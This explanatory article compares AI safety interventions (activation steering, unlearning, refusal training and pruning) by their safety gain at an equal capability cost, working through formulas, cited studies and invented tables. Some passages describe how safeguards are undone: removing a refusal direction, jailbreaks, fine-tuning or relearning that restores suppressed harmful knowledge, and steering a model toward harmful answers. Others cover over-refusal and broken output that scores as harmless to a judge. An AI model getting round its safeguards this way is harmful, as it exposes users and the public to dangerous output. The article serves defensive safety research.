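# Comparing AI Safety Interventions at Equal Capability Cost

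## What it means to compare safety interventions at equal capability cost

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A safety intervention is a change to a trained model, or to how it runs, meant to reduce harmful behaviour or remove dangerous knowledge. Developers can train the model to decline harmful requests, train particular knowledge out of it, delete parts of it, or alter its internal signals while it runs. Most such changes also make the model somewhat worse at things people want from it, like arithmetic or answering an innocent question about medication.

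This side effect makes interventions hard to compare. If one method stops more harmful answers than another, it may be the better method, or researchers may have applied it more strongly and accepted more damage to the model's capabilities. Comparing at equal capability cost is a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers adjust both methods until they cause the same amount of damage, then measure how much each improves safety.

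### Four families of intervention

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from those weights and the input text. Unlearning, refusal training and pruning change the weights, while steering changes the activations without changing the weights.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations at run time or removes one. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that represents it, and add that vector at certain layers while the model generates text. The vector is often computed by subtraction. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the average activation on prompts a model should refuse, subtracts the average on harmless prompts, and scales the result to length one to get a direction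 r. Adding r turns an activation x into x + αr, where α sets the strength, and makes refusal more likely. Removing r replaces x with x − (x·r)r, which deletes the part of x along r. Removing the refusal direction makes a model less safe, so a defender would instead remove a direction tied to harmful behaviour. Results depend heavily on α, according to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), and finding a good value has traditionally required an exhaustive search.

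Unlearning is further training that tries to remove knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose content should go, and a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, treat a recipe called gradient difference as the basic one. It trains the model to minimise

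−(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set),

where loss is a number that is high when the model gave the correct text a low probability. The first term drives the loss on the forget set up, and the second holds the loss on everything else down. A smaller λ, a higher learning rate or more training steps all make the unlearning stronger.

In refusal training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. Many also collect human judgements about which of two replies is better and train the model towards the preferred one. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as a known result of this training. The strength of the training depends on the number of training steps, the share of safety examples and, in effect, the kind of example. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained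 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on two safety datasets. The one built from direct refusals restored more safety than the other, SafeChain, but also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score every weight by how much removing it would raise the loss on harmful answers. They select the highest-scoring fraction, exclude any weights that also rank high for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals). Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, instead remove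 whole neurons, 2% of them at a time. In both methods, the share removed determines the strength of the intervention.

Engineers usually prune models to make them smaller and cheaper rather than safer, and pruning can make them less safe. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing layers from small models reduced the share of unsafe prompts they refused from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%.

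### Gain, cost and budget

The safety gain of an intervention is the reduction it achieves in the targeted behaviour or knowledge, for instance the fall in the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Its capability cost is the loss of useful ability relative to the model before the intervention. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the cost as a subtraction:

cost = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

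where Φ is the score on a set of general tests and θ_pre and θ_safe are the weights before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same with a reasoning score and counts the cost as zero if the score does not fall.

The older name for this cost is the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by testing models with and without a prompt that encouraged good behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as benchmark losses in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

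The tax can be negative, meaning that the intervention improves capability. Askell and colleagues found that the prompt made their smaller models worse at Python coding problems and the two largest better.

Φ is only one possible measure of cost. Researchers also use the loss on ordinary text, ratings from a judge (often another language model), and KL divergence, which measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike proposes measuring cost in computation. If the safer model needs T% more computation at run time to match the original model's score, the tax is T%. For example, if it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. These measures can disagree, so a cost figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

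Four sets of test material turn up again and again:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects and serves as a test of general knowledge.
- WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a lower score after unlearning counts as a safety gain.
- TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, which researchers first teach to a model and then try to remove in part.
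- WikiText consists of ordinary Wikipedia articles, on which researchers check how well a model still predicts plain text.

A safety method run at one setting yields one operating point, a pair of safety gain and capability cost. For example, *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that steering a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model cut its unsafe outputs by 40.8% on average while preserving 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. We can't tell from that pair alone what the same method would achieve at half or double the capability cost.

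To compare interventions at equal capability cost, one needs each method's trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best combinations of safety gain and capability cost the method can reach across all its settings. To draw it, researchers run the method at many strengths and discard every point for which another point has at least as much gain at no more cost and is strictly better on one of the two. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) does this for two training methods, using six copies of the model saved during each training run, but its cost measure is unwanted change in the model's other values rather than lost ability. Pochinkov and Schoots did measure lost ability. When they pruned coding ability from a model with 6.7 billion weights, a 5% drop in accuracy on general text came with a drop of around 35% on code, and a 20% drop came with one of around 80%.

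A budget is the largest capability cost that a comparison allows, stated in one cost measure. In symbols, if a setting s of some method has gain G(s) and cost C(s), the method's result at budget b is

G*(b) = the largest G(s) among all settings with C(s) ≤ b.

Method A beats method B at budget b when A's G*(b) is the larger. The b never drops out of that definition.

Raising a method's strength moves it along its curve, while improving the method shifts the whole curve. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the curve by mixing some of the original training objective back in. This greatly reduced the benchmark losses, and human raters liked the resulting model just as much.

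### Two methods, two budgets

The numbers in this example are invented. Methods A and B both block harmful requests, and capability cost is the number of points lost on a benchmark.

| Benchmark loss allowed | A blocks | B blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 60% | 80% |
| 6 points | 90% | 82% |

At a capability loss of 2 points, B is ahead by 20 percentage points, while at a loss of 6 points, A is ahead by 8. Which intervention is better therefore depends on how much capability loss a developer can accept. One who can accept only 2 points should use B, and one who can accept 6 should use A. The two curves cross somewhere between 2 and 6 points, but comparisons at only two levels aren't enough to locate the crossing.

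Now suppose that A's inventors publish it at its 6-point setting and compare it with B at B's usual 2-point setting. Their table shows 90% for A and 80% for B. Both figures are correct, but a reader will conclude that A is the safer method, even though it gave up three times as much capability and would have scored far below B if both had given up 2 points.

The ranking of methods depends on the budget when their curves cross, but some rankings hold at every budget of interest. If a third method, C, blocked 95% for a loss of 1 point, it would beat A and B at both budgets in the table, and anyone who could accept that loss could choose C without comparing further.

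### The case for equal budgets

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that changing a method's strength setting can usually make a model safer but less capable, as the pruning figures above illustrate. The second is that researchers choose strength settings separately for each method, so two reported results will rarely have the same capability loss. If both are true, a difference in safety between two results reflects both the quality of the methods and their strength settings, and comparing the methods at equal capability loss is the obvious way to separate the two.

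Wang and colleagues show that ranking unlearning methods on removal alone can put a broken model first. The methods they compared included gradient ascent, which only drives up the loss on the forget set, and negative preference optimisation, a later, gentler method related to it. They measured roughly how much of a text each model could still complete from its opening. After gradient ascent, the score was close to zero on both the forget set and the retain set, and they describe the resulting model as completely useless. Negative preference optimisation preserved much more of the other knowledge but also left a good deal of the targeted knowledge in place. To compare methods fairly, they restore each unlearned model to nearly its original performance on the retain set before measuring how much it has forgotten.

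Orgad and colleagues reach the same position from a different question, whether harmful behaviour can be separated from useful ability inside a model. They argue that separability is a property of the whole trade-off, "not of any one operating point", so they varied the share of pruned weights and compared the resulting curves.

### The main objection

Comparing the four families at an equal loss of capability can hide their different purposes. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which leaves it in the model but inaccessible, from removing it. Steering can only suppress a capability, because it doesn't change the weights. Refusal training also mostly suppresses. Unlearning aims to remove capabilities, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which the supposedly removed knowledge came back. In a relearning test, researchers train the model a little further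 to see whether the knowledge returns. Pruning, as Orgad and colleagues used it, was also a form of suppression. Their pruned models produced far fewer harmful answers but could still explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning (brief further training) on a few harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour.

Two interventions might each block 80% of harmful requests for a 2-point benchmark loss but differ in how well they survive retraining. That difference may not matter to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it should matter a lot to one that publishes the weights, since anyone can then retrain the model.

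Pochinkov and Schoots concluded that their pruning method was difficult to compare with a steering method called ActAdd. Their pruning raised a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) 64-fold on code, as intended, and also doubled it on general text. ActAdd had shown no rise in perplexity, but it had only pushed a model towards the concept of weddings, while the pruning had removed a broad skill.

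Interventions also differ in which capabilities they damage. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that earlier steering methods did particularly severe harm to mathematical reasoning. In the pruning experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the largest loss was in following instructions, and the pruned models also refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. MMLU scores would reflect little of this damage, so a method could stay within a budget set in MMLU points and still do serious harm.

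This objection has little force against comparisons within one family, such as two unlearning methods with the same forget set, because their purposes and the damage they do are much alike. It is serious for comparisons between families. An equal budget is then informative only if both methods aim at the same target and the cost measure covers the damage each tends to do. If the goal is removal, the safety score must also include a relearning test. Dropping the equal budget would not help, because the methods would still differ in purpose and would also be applied at different strengths.

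## How capability cost grows with the strength of an intervention

Capability cost usually grows slowly at first and then quickly. Training has already brought the model's loss on ordinary text close to a minimum, and near a minimum a small step in any direction changes the loss very little. A step twice as long raises it about four times as much. Safety is not at its best value at the starting point, so even a small step can improve it in proportion to the step's length. For a small strength s, the safety gain G and the capability cost C are then

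G(s) ≈ g·s and C(s) ≈ a·s²,

where g and a are constants that depend on the method and the model. Setting C(s) equal to a budget b and solving for s gives G*(b) ≈ g·√(b/a). Four times the budget therefore buys only twice the gain. All of this holds for small changes only, and the interventions people actually use are often not small.

### The argument for steering

Steering replaces an activation h with

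h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength setting. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a linear gain and a quadratic cost for this update. Their safety measure, B, is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Their helpfulness measure, P, is the probability that the model answers an unrelated question correctly.

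A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Steering changes the scores by amounts roughly proportional to α. Suppose the request is harmful and v is a good safety direction. Then the scores of aligned answers all rise relative to those of misaligned answers, and the gap widens in proportion to α. This leads to a lower bound on safety,

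B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B₀),

where B₀ is the value without steering and k reflects how cleanly v separates the two kinds of answer. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at +1, and its middle stretch is close to a straight line.

Now suppose the question is about medical genetics. A direction for harmlessness has no reason to favour the right answer, so it raises some wrong answers relative to the right one and lowers others. These pushes don't cancel out, because the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ is about 1 + x²/2, which is more than 1. The linear terms vanish, and the wrong answers together gain weight in proportion to α². In slightly simplified notation, the resulting upper bound on helpfulness is

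P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c·(1 + qα²)),

where P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, q measures the size of the random pushes, and c, a number between 0 and 1, says how tight the bound is.

Wolf and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 13B, steering the raw model towards harmless and non-racist answers and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. A coefficient of α = 2.5 was enough to change the sign of B in every case. At that strength, the probability of correct answers on three MMLU subjects had fallen only moderately. That probability and the scores on a coding test were both highest near α = 0.

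The theorems give only bounds, so they are weaker than the phrase "linear gain, quadratic cost" suggests. In the fits to real data, c was at most 0.5, so for a question that the model gets right half the time, the upper bound at α = 0 is at least 67%. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out that weak steering improves the model's performance. The evidence that helpfulness falls along a parabola comes from the measurements.

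### Where the assumptions fail

The gain bound requires v to separate every aligned answer from every misaligned one by a fixed margin. Wolf and colleagues checked the average distance between the two groups, a condition that is easier to meet. They estimated k at 0.1 to 0.4 from the model's internals and at 0.5 to 3 by fitting the bound to measured behaviour. They attribute the difference to how they estimated the margin, and they also prove a version of the theorem for imperfect separation.

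Even with perfect separation, the gain may not be linear at first. The slope of the bound at α = 0 is k(1 − B₀²), which is 0.75k for a model with B₀ = −0.5 but only 0.04k for one with B₀ = −0.98. A model that almost always complies with harmful requests may therefore improve very little until α is fairly large, and by then it has already lost some capability. At a small capability budget, steering would look useless on such a model.

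The cost bound assumes that v is random with respect to the right answer. Wolf and colleagues found roughly normal, random-looking shifts among the ten most likely tokens on MMLU questions, which supports the assumption for that test. The assumption fails when the direction affects the skill being tested. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on 500 mathematics problems at different strengths of a vector that changes how a small Qwen model reasons. Accuracy was 18.2% without steering, 42.6% at α = −100 and 7.0% at α = +50, so it did not peak at zero. This vector was not a safety intervention, but a safety vector that also affected how long or how carefully a model reasons could produce a similar curve on a mathematics benchmark.

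Both bounds also assume that the activations in the last layer move in proportion to α, which is true only for small α. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out what happens beyond that range in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they prove that the loss on that data rises as α² for α near zero, with no linear term. In a real transformer, however, a normalisation step rescales the activations before the model computes its scores. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the rest of the activation, and after rescaling only the direction of v is left. The scores then no longer depend on the prompt, so the loss levels off.

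Their measurements on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters show this shape, with a U around zero and a plateau on either side. The presence of the target concept in the output mostly followed an S-curve. Because of the plateau, a quadratic fitted at low strengths will overstate the loss at very high ones. This hardly matters in practice, since a model on the plateau is already useless.

It is less clear why output gets so much worse between the two regimes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers two hypotheses. A large step may push activations outside the range later layers received in training, or v may overlap with unrelated features and change those too.

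### When a low harm score means broken output

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied steering strength in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, and their results show how this breakdown affects a safety score. Their steering pushes the model towards harm rather than safety, but the measurement problem is the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, took the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models, and added it to the original at layers 0 to 15. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. One judge model rated each answer for harmfulness and for coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers with a coherence score above 50 counted as coherent.

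| Strength | Coherent answers, of 313 | Coherent and harmful, of 313 | Mean coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.30 |

The number of coherent harmful answers rose from 27 at strength 2 to a peak of 117 at strength 2.5, then fell at higher strengths because most of the output was no longer readable. The drop doesn't mean the model became safer, since 40 of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3 (63%) were harmful. At strength 5, the model produced things like stray formatting markers instead of sentences.

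Such text passes as harmless because of how the judge scores answers to these requests. If the model didn't refuse, the judge rates its answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is, and the harm score is (convincing + specific − 2)/8. Gibberish gets 1 on both, so its harm score is zero, the same as a clear refusal. A safety intervention strong enough to make the model produce only gibberish would therefore get a perfect score. *Chain of Risk* reports that steering a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model toward safer behaviour continuously over a stretch of text could produce degenerate output even when the judge's safety score looked favourable. Some researchers guard against this by requiring a minimum coherence rating.

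Strength numbers also have no common unit. Cao and colleagues applied strength 3 to the same model and counted 105 coherent harmful answers when steering layers 22 to 25, against 40 for layers 0 to 15. Setting two steering methods to the same α would therefore not give a useful comparison.

### Unlearning

Unlearning gets stronger over a training run. In the gradient-difference recipe, λ sets the weight of the retain term. The model starts out good at the retain set, so the retain term has almost no gradient and hardly affects the first steps. It begins to counteract the forgetting only after performance on the retain set has dropped somewhat. Capability cost therefore stays flat at first and then climbs, and λ largely determines whether it levels off.

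With a small λ, the capability cost may not level off, because the forget term gets stronger as it succeeds. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's own score has size 1 − p. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the push on that score grows ninefold. The loss also has no upper limit, so the forget term keeps pushing the probability down however low it gets. This helps explain why gradient ascent, which has no retain term, left the model useless in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Negative preference optimisation is gentler because it shrinks the push on a text as the text's probability drops below its original value.

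The learning rate and the number of steps are partly interchangeable. As long as the steps are small and point in a similar direction, the distance the weights travel is roughly proportional to the rate times the number of steps, and the capability cost grows with the square of that distance. Doubling either one therefore roughly quadruples the capability cost. This relationship fails at high learning rates, because a single step can move the model past the region where the retain term would have corrected it. Two checkpoints saved a few steps apart may then have very different capability costs.

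The retain weight also protects only what the retain set covers. If the set consists of encyclopaedia articles, a larger λ will preserve the loss on those articles well but may do much less to preserve coding ability.

### Pruning

Pruning methods generally remove the highest-ranked weights first, so early removals take out weights that matter a lot for the unwanted behaviour and little for anything else. Later removals take out weights that contribute less to harmful answers and more to ordinary ones, so each removal reduces the unwanted behaviour less and damages capability more. Damage can also compound, because a network can often make up for one missing neuron but not for the loss of all the neurons that do a similar job.

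The coding-removal experiment by Pochinkov and Schoots gives two measured points on the curve. Up to the first point, performance on code fell by about 7% for each 1% drop in general accuracy. Between the first point and the second, it fell by only about 3% for each 1%, so the returns diminished steeply. The total drop in general accuracy was four times as large at the second point as at the first. The square-root rule from the start of this section therefore predicts twice the drop on code, or 70%, which is not far from the measured 80%. However, two points can't establish the shape of the curve.

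### Refusal training

Developers can adjust the strength of refusal training in at least three ways besides running it for longer.

Researchers can also change the data mix. A larger share of harmful requests paired with refusals makes the model refuse more and, beyond some point, causes over-refusal. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, counteracts this. Changing the mix can move a method along its trade-off curve or shift the curve, as mixing in the pretraining objective did for InstructGPT.

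Developers can add a KL penalty to the training loss, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the distance the model moves. If the safety gain grows linearly with that distance, the best compromise moves the model a distance proportional to 1/β, so doubling β halves the gain and cuts the divergence to a quarter.

They can also scale the weight change after training is over. If θ₀ are the original weights and θ_safe the trained ones, they can use

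θ(s) = θ₀ + s·(θ_safe − θ₀)

for any s between 0 and 1. This is cheap, because one training run yields a whole range of operating points. Under the small-change rule, s = 0.5 would keep half the gain for a quarter of the cost. A full round of safety training may be too large a change for the rule to apply, so the intermediate models still need testing.

According to Wolf and colleagues, a single step of preference training is formally equivalent to steering with a coefficient equal to the learning rate. They still expect training to preserve helpfulness better than steering. Their reason is that training takes many small steps on several behaviours, and each step can correct side effects of earlier ones, whereas steering takes one large step in one direction. They left the comparison of the two cost curves to future work.

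### Interventions that act only on some inputs

So far the strength setting has applied to every input alike. Many recent steering methods add a gate, a rule that decides when to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to estimate how much a token's activation t resembles those from toxic text. The estimate h(t) lies between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

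(1 − h(t))·t + h(t)·T(t),

where T is any existing steering method. Harmless-looking tokens pass through almost unchanged, and toxic-looking ones get nearly the full treatment.

The average cost of such a method is roughly the share of test inputs that trigger it, multiplied by the cost on those inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering costs 10 accuracy points whenever it triggers, and that it triggers on 2% of general-knowledge questions but 40% of toxicology questions:

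general knowledge: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points
toxicology: 0.40 × 10 = 4 points

Both lines use the same model and strength setting. The method stays within a 2-point budget on the first test but exceeds it on the second. The first result should give little reassurance to a developer whose users are mostly toxicologists.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) measures how far each token's activation lies along an honesty direction and steers only the tokens below a threshold. One of its methods moves every such token to a fixed target value. This method preserved general capabilities on Qwen3.6-27B but reduced them on Llama-3.3-70B. On Llama, ordinary tokens from MMLU and from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, fell below or close to the threshold, so the method steered much of the benchmark text.

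Another of their methods reflects each token across the threshold, so a token just below it barely moves. This method preserved capabilities best. Uniform steering, which has no gate, reduced scores on all three capability benchmarks even at the strength they selected as best. The capability cost of a gated method thus depends both on how often the gate opens and on how far the method moves a token when the gate opens by mistake.

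Gating can also increase the safety gain. In *Chain of Risk*, the steering method has a separate direction for each of twenty safety principles and uses only those that seem relevant to the prompt. On a small ablation set, this gating lowered the unsafe rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 45 percentage points, compared with 5 points for applying all twenty directions to every prompt.

For the same loss of capability, a gate allows stronger steering on the inputs that need it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods while allowing perplexity on Wikipedia to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%. On Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), a standard steering vector cut the toxicity score from 25.5% to 13.7% within those limits, and the same vector with a gate cut it to 8.6%. However, Wikipedia sentences and exam questions contain little that should open a toxicity gate. Harmless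 text about abuse or hate speech would probably open it more often, so the gate's advantage could well be smaller on such text.

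## Measuring the cost by language-model loss or KL divergence

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues stated one of their two limits as a rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Such measures are convenient because they need only some text and the model's token probabilities, with no exam questions or judge. They also detect changes too small to change even one benchmark answer. The two usual choices are the loss and the KL divergence, which can give quite different numbers for the same change to a model.

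### Loss, perplexity and KL

Take a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N. Let p₀ be the original model's next-token probabilities and p the changed model's. The changed model's cross-entropy loss on this text is

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens).

The language-model loss L is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token and log is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2.5 is a perplexity of about 12, the same as that of a uniform distribution over 12 tokens.

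The KL divergence compares the two models' whole lists of probabilities:

KL(original ‖ changed) = (1/N) · Σₜ Σᵥ p₀(v | earlier tokens) · log [ p₀(v | earlier tokens) / p(v | earlier tokens) ],

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions throughout the text and positive otherwise.

Two papers that both set a 5% limit may allow very different amounts of degradation if one applies the limit to perplexity and the other to loss. A 5% rise in perplexity is always a rise of 0.049 in loss. A 5% rise in a loss of 2.5 is 0.125, which raises perplexity by 13%.

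### When the rise in loss equals the KL

Suppose that at some position the next token follows a distribution q. The expected rise in loss is then

ΔL = Σᵥ q(v) · log [ p₀(v) / p(v) ].

The KL at that position contains the same logarithm but weights it by p₀(v) instead of q(v). Subtracting one from the other gives

ΔL − KL = Σᵥ [ q(v) − p₀(v) ] · log [ p₀(v) / p(v) ].

This is guaranteed to be zero only if q = p₀, meaning the text follows the distribution that the original model predicts. That holds for text sampled from the original model, but generally not for text written by people.

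Loss and KL divergence can differ widely. In an invented example, human writers use "big" half the time and "large" half the time at some point in a text, while the original model assigns "big" a probability of 70% and "large" 30%.

| Changed model: big / large | Rise in expected loss | KL(original ‖ changed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% / 70% | 0 | 0.34 |
| 50% / 50% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

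In the first row, the model's bias has been replaced by an equal bias in the opposite direction. The model predicts human text exactly as well as before, but the KL is the highest in the table. In the second row, the model predicts human text better than before, and the KL is still positive. Only in the third row does the model predict human text worse, and the KL there is less than half that in the first row.

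A KL budget therefore counts harmless changes as costs, such as a new preference between synonyms. Loss, however, can fall even when the model's behaviour shifts. For unlearning methods with a retain term, if the retain set resembles the text used to measure cost, training on it can lower the loss on that text and offset some of the damage from forgetting. The total may then show no cost. Under KL, improvements can't offset damage, since every departure from the original predictions adds to the divergence.

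In *RepSelect*, an unlearning study, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) chose KL because they found it less noisy than the loss on the retain set and because it rose almost without interruption during unlearning. The loss is noisier because at each position it depends on the one token that came next, while KL averages over all possible next tokens. For a small change to the model, on text that follows the original model's predictions, the rise in loss at a single position has a variance of about twice the KL. At a KL of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.14 per token, or fourteen times the quantity being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 then requires about 20,000 tokens, even if we treat the tokens as independent.

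### Forgetting before and after a 0.1% rise in loss

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) used the smallest loss budget in this literature, which may also be the most informative. They asked whether damage to general performance predicts how easily the forgotten knowledge comes back.

CIR starts from the premise that ordinary unlearning affects far more than its target. For example, one way to make "Paris" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of France is to damage the model's concept of a capital. In a small Llama model, the weight update that would unlearn the French capital had a cosine similarity of 84% with the one that would unlearn the Spanish capital. CIR is meant to avoid this overlap. Each weight update is a product of the activations entering a part of the network and the gradients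 coming back to it. CIR finds the directions that are most common in both across the training texts, removes them, and computes the update from what remains.

To test durability, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times on Llama-3.1-8B, targeting the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They split each run at the point where the loss on the retain set first exceeded its initial value by 0.1%. After each run, they tested relearning in the same way, by training the model on other facts from the same field. This usually reversed the forgetting that came after the 0.1% point, but accuracy on the WMDP questions never rose above its level at that point, so the earlier forgetting survived.

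If this holds generally, the loss budget both makes a comparison fair and separates durable forgetting from forgetting that further training undoes. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so the same runs that support the rule were used to set its threshold. All 50 runs also used variants of CIR, on one model and one set of questions. The runs were fairly diverse within that method, with different loss functions, learning rates and numbers of removed directions, and some had no retain training. We can't tell from them whether a gradient-difference run has the same threshold, or any threshold at all.

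For the main comparison, Sondej and Yang used a different text, WikiText, and stopped each method when its loss on that text crossed a limit. They compared CIR with gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, a method that trains the model's activations on harmful text to stop resembling the original ones. When the limit was 0.1% for all three methods, neither gradient difference nor Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point, even after tuning for that limit. They then raised the limit to 3% for those two methods, tuned them again, and kept CIR at 0.1%. After relearning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was about 80 times that of the better alternative on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity.

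So the published comparison is not at equal cost, but it still supports the ranking. A method's best result can't get worse as the budget grows, because every setting allowed at 0.1% is also allowed at 3%. If CIR at 0.1% beats the rivals at 3%, it also beats them at any equal budget in between, provided the tuning found roughly the best each rival could do and WikiText loss is an acceptable cost measure.

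The multiples are less reliable than the ranking. The claim that CIR disrupts the model 30 times less is the ratio of the two limits that Sondej and Yang chose. The ratios of accuracy reductions combine results obtained under different limits and have small denominators. With invented figures, a reduction of 40 points is 80 times a reduction of half a point but only 40 times a reduction of one point, and half a point on a test of this size is less than one question. The higher limit may also have helped the other methods less than its size suggests, if forgetting gained beyond the first 0.1% of disruption tends not to survive relearning. Raising CIR's limit to 1% on the cybersecurity questions hardly improved its result after relearning.

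The same group has used several budgets. A few months earlier, in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) had rejected runs whose retain loss rose by more than 0.05, a margin meant to allow for random fluctuation. For a model with a starting loss of 2.5, that margin is 20 times the budget CIR later got. In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues dropped the handicap and stopped every method at a KL of 0.01 on 128 WikiText passages, and also tried other KL budgets. If WikiText followed the original model's predictions exactly, a KL of 0.01 would correspond to a 0.4% rise in that loss of 2.5. It doesn't, so converting the older budgets into the new one requires measuring both loss and KL.

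### Converting loss into lost training compute

A loss increase of 0.01 means little to most people. One way to make it concrete is to ask how much less computation would have produced an equally poor predictor in the first place. Loss usually falls with training compute C along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−β),

where E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training would remove, and A and β are constants fitted to several training runs. The remainder, R = L − E, is the reducible loss. If an intervention raises the loss by Δ, the changed model predicts text as well as one trained with compute

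C′ = C · (1 + Δ/R)^(−1/β).

With illustrative values of R = 1.0 and β = 0.05, a loss increase of 0.01 gives C′/C = 1.01^(−20) ≈ 0.82, which is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. With the same values and a starting loss of 2.5, CIR's limit of a 0.1% loss increase is equivalent to losing about 5% of the compute, and the rival methods' 3% limit is equivalent to losing about 76%.

These figures depend heavily on the constants. For small changes, the lost share is roughly Δ/(βR). With β = 0.1 instead of 0.05, the 18% becomes 9.5%. With R = 0.5 and β still 0.05, it becomes 33%. Researchers therefore need to fit the curve for the model family and text they are studying. This requires training several models from scratch, which few unlearning or steering studies do.

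In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that acts during pretraining. While a model with 254 million parameters learned from Wikipedia, they let articles labelled as biology update only a small reserved part of the network (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block). Afterwards they set that part to zero. For comparison, they trained models on data with the biology articles removed, and on data with medicine, chemistry and earth science removed as well. To convert each final loss into a share of the baseline's compute, they fitted separate curves for three kinds of text, using models of four sizes.

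| Text | Reserved part set to zero | Weak filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology (the target) | 99% | 95% | 96% |

The negative numbers are gains. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they saw more general text in place of what the filter had removed. The paper gives the first cell as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The last row is the safety gain, in the same unit as the cost, so the two can be compared directly. For a developer who cares only about general knowledge, both filters look better than the new method on cost and nearly as good on removal. The new method's advantage over the strict filter is in the middle row.

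Shilov and colleagues fitted their curves without the irreducible term E. This matters little for small compute penalties inside the range of models they trained, because the fitted exponent adjusts to match the local slope, but it matters more towards the edge of that range. The smallest of the four models used about 1.8% of the compute of the largest, so the 99% penalty for biology, equivalent to training on about 1% of the compute, lies outside the data. Also, a model with a 5% penalty predicts text as well as one trained on 5% less compute, but it may not have the same mix of abilities.

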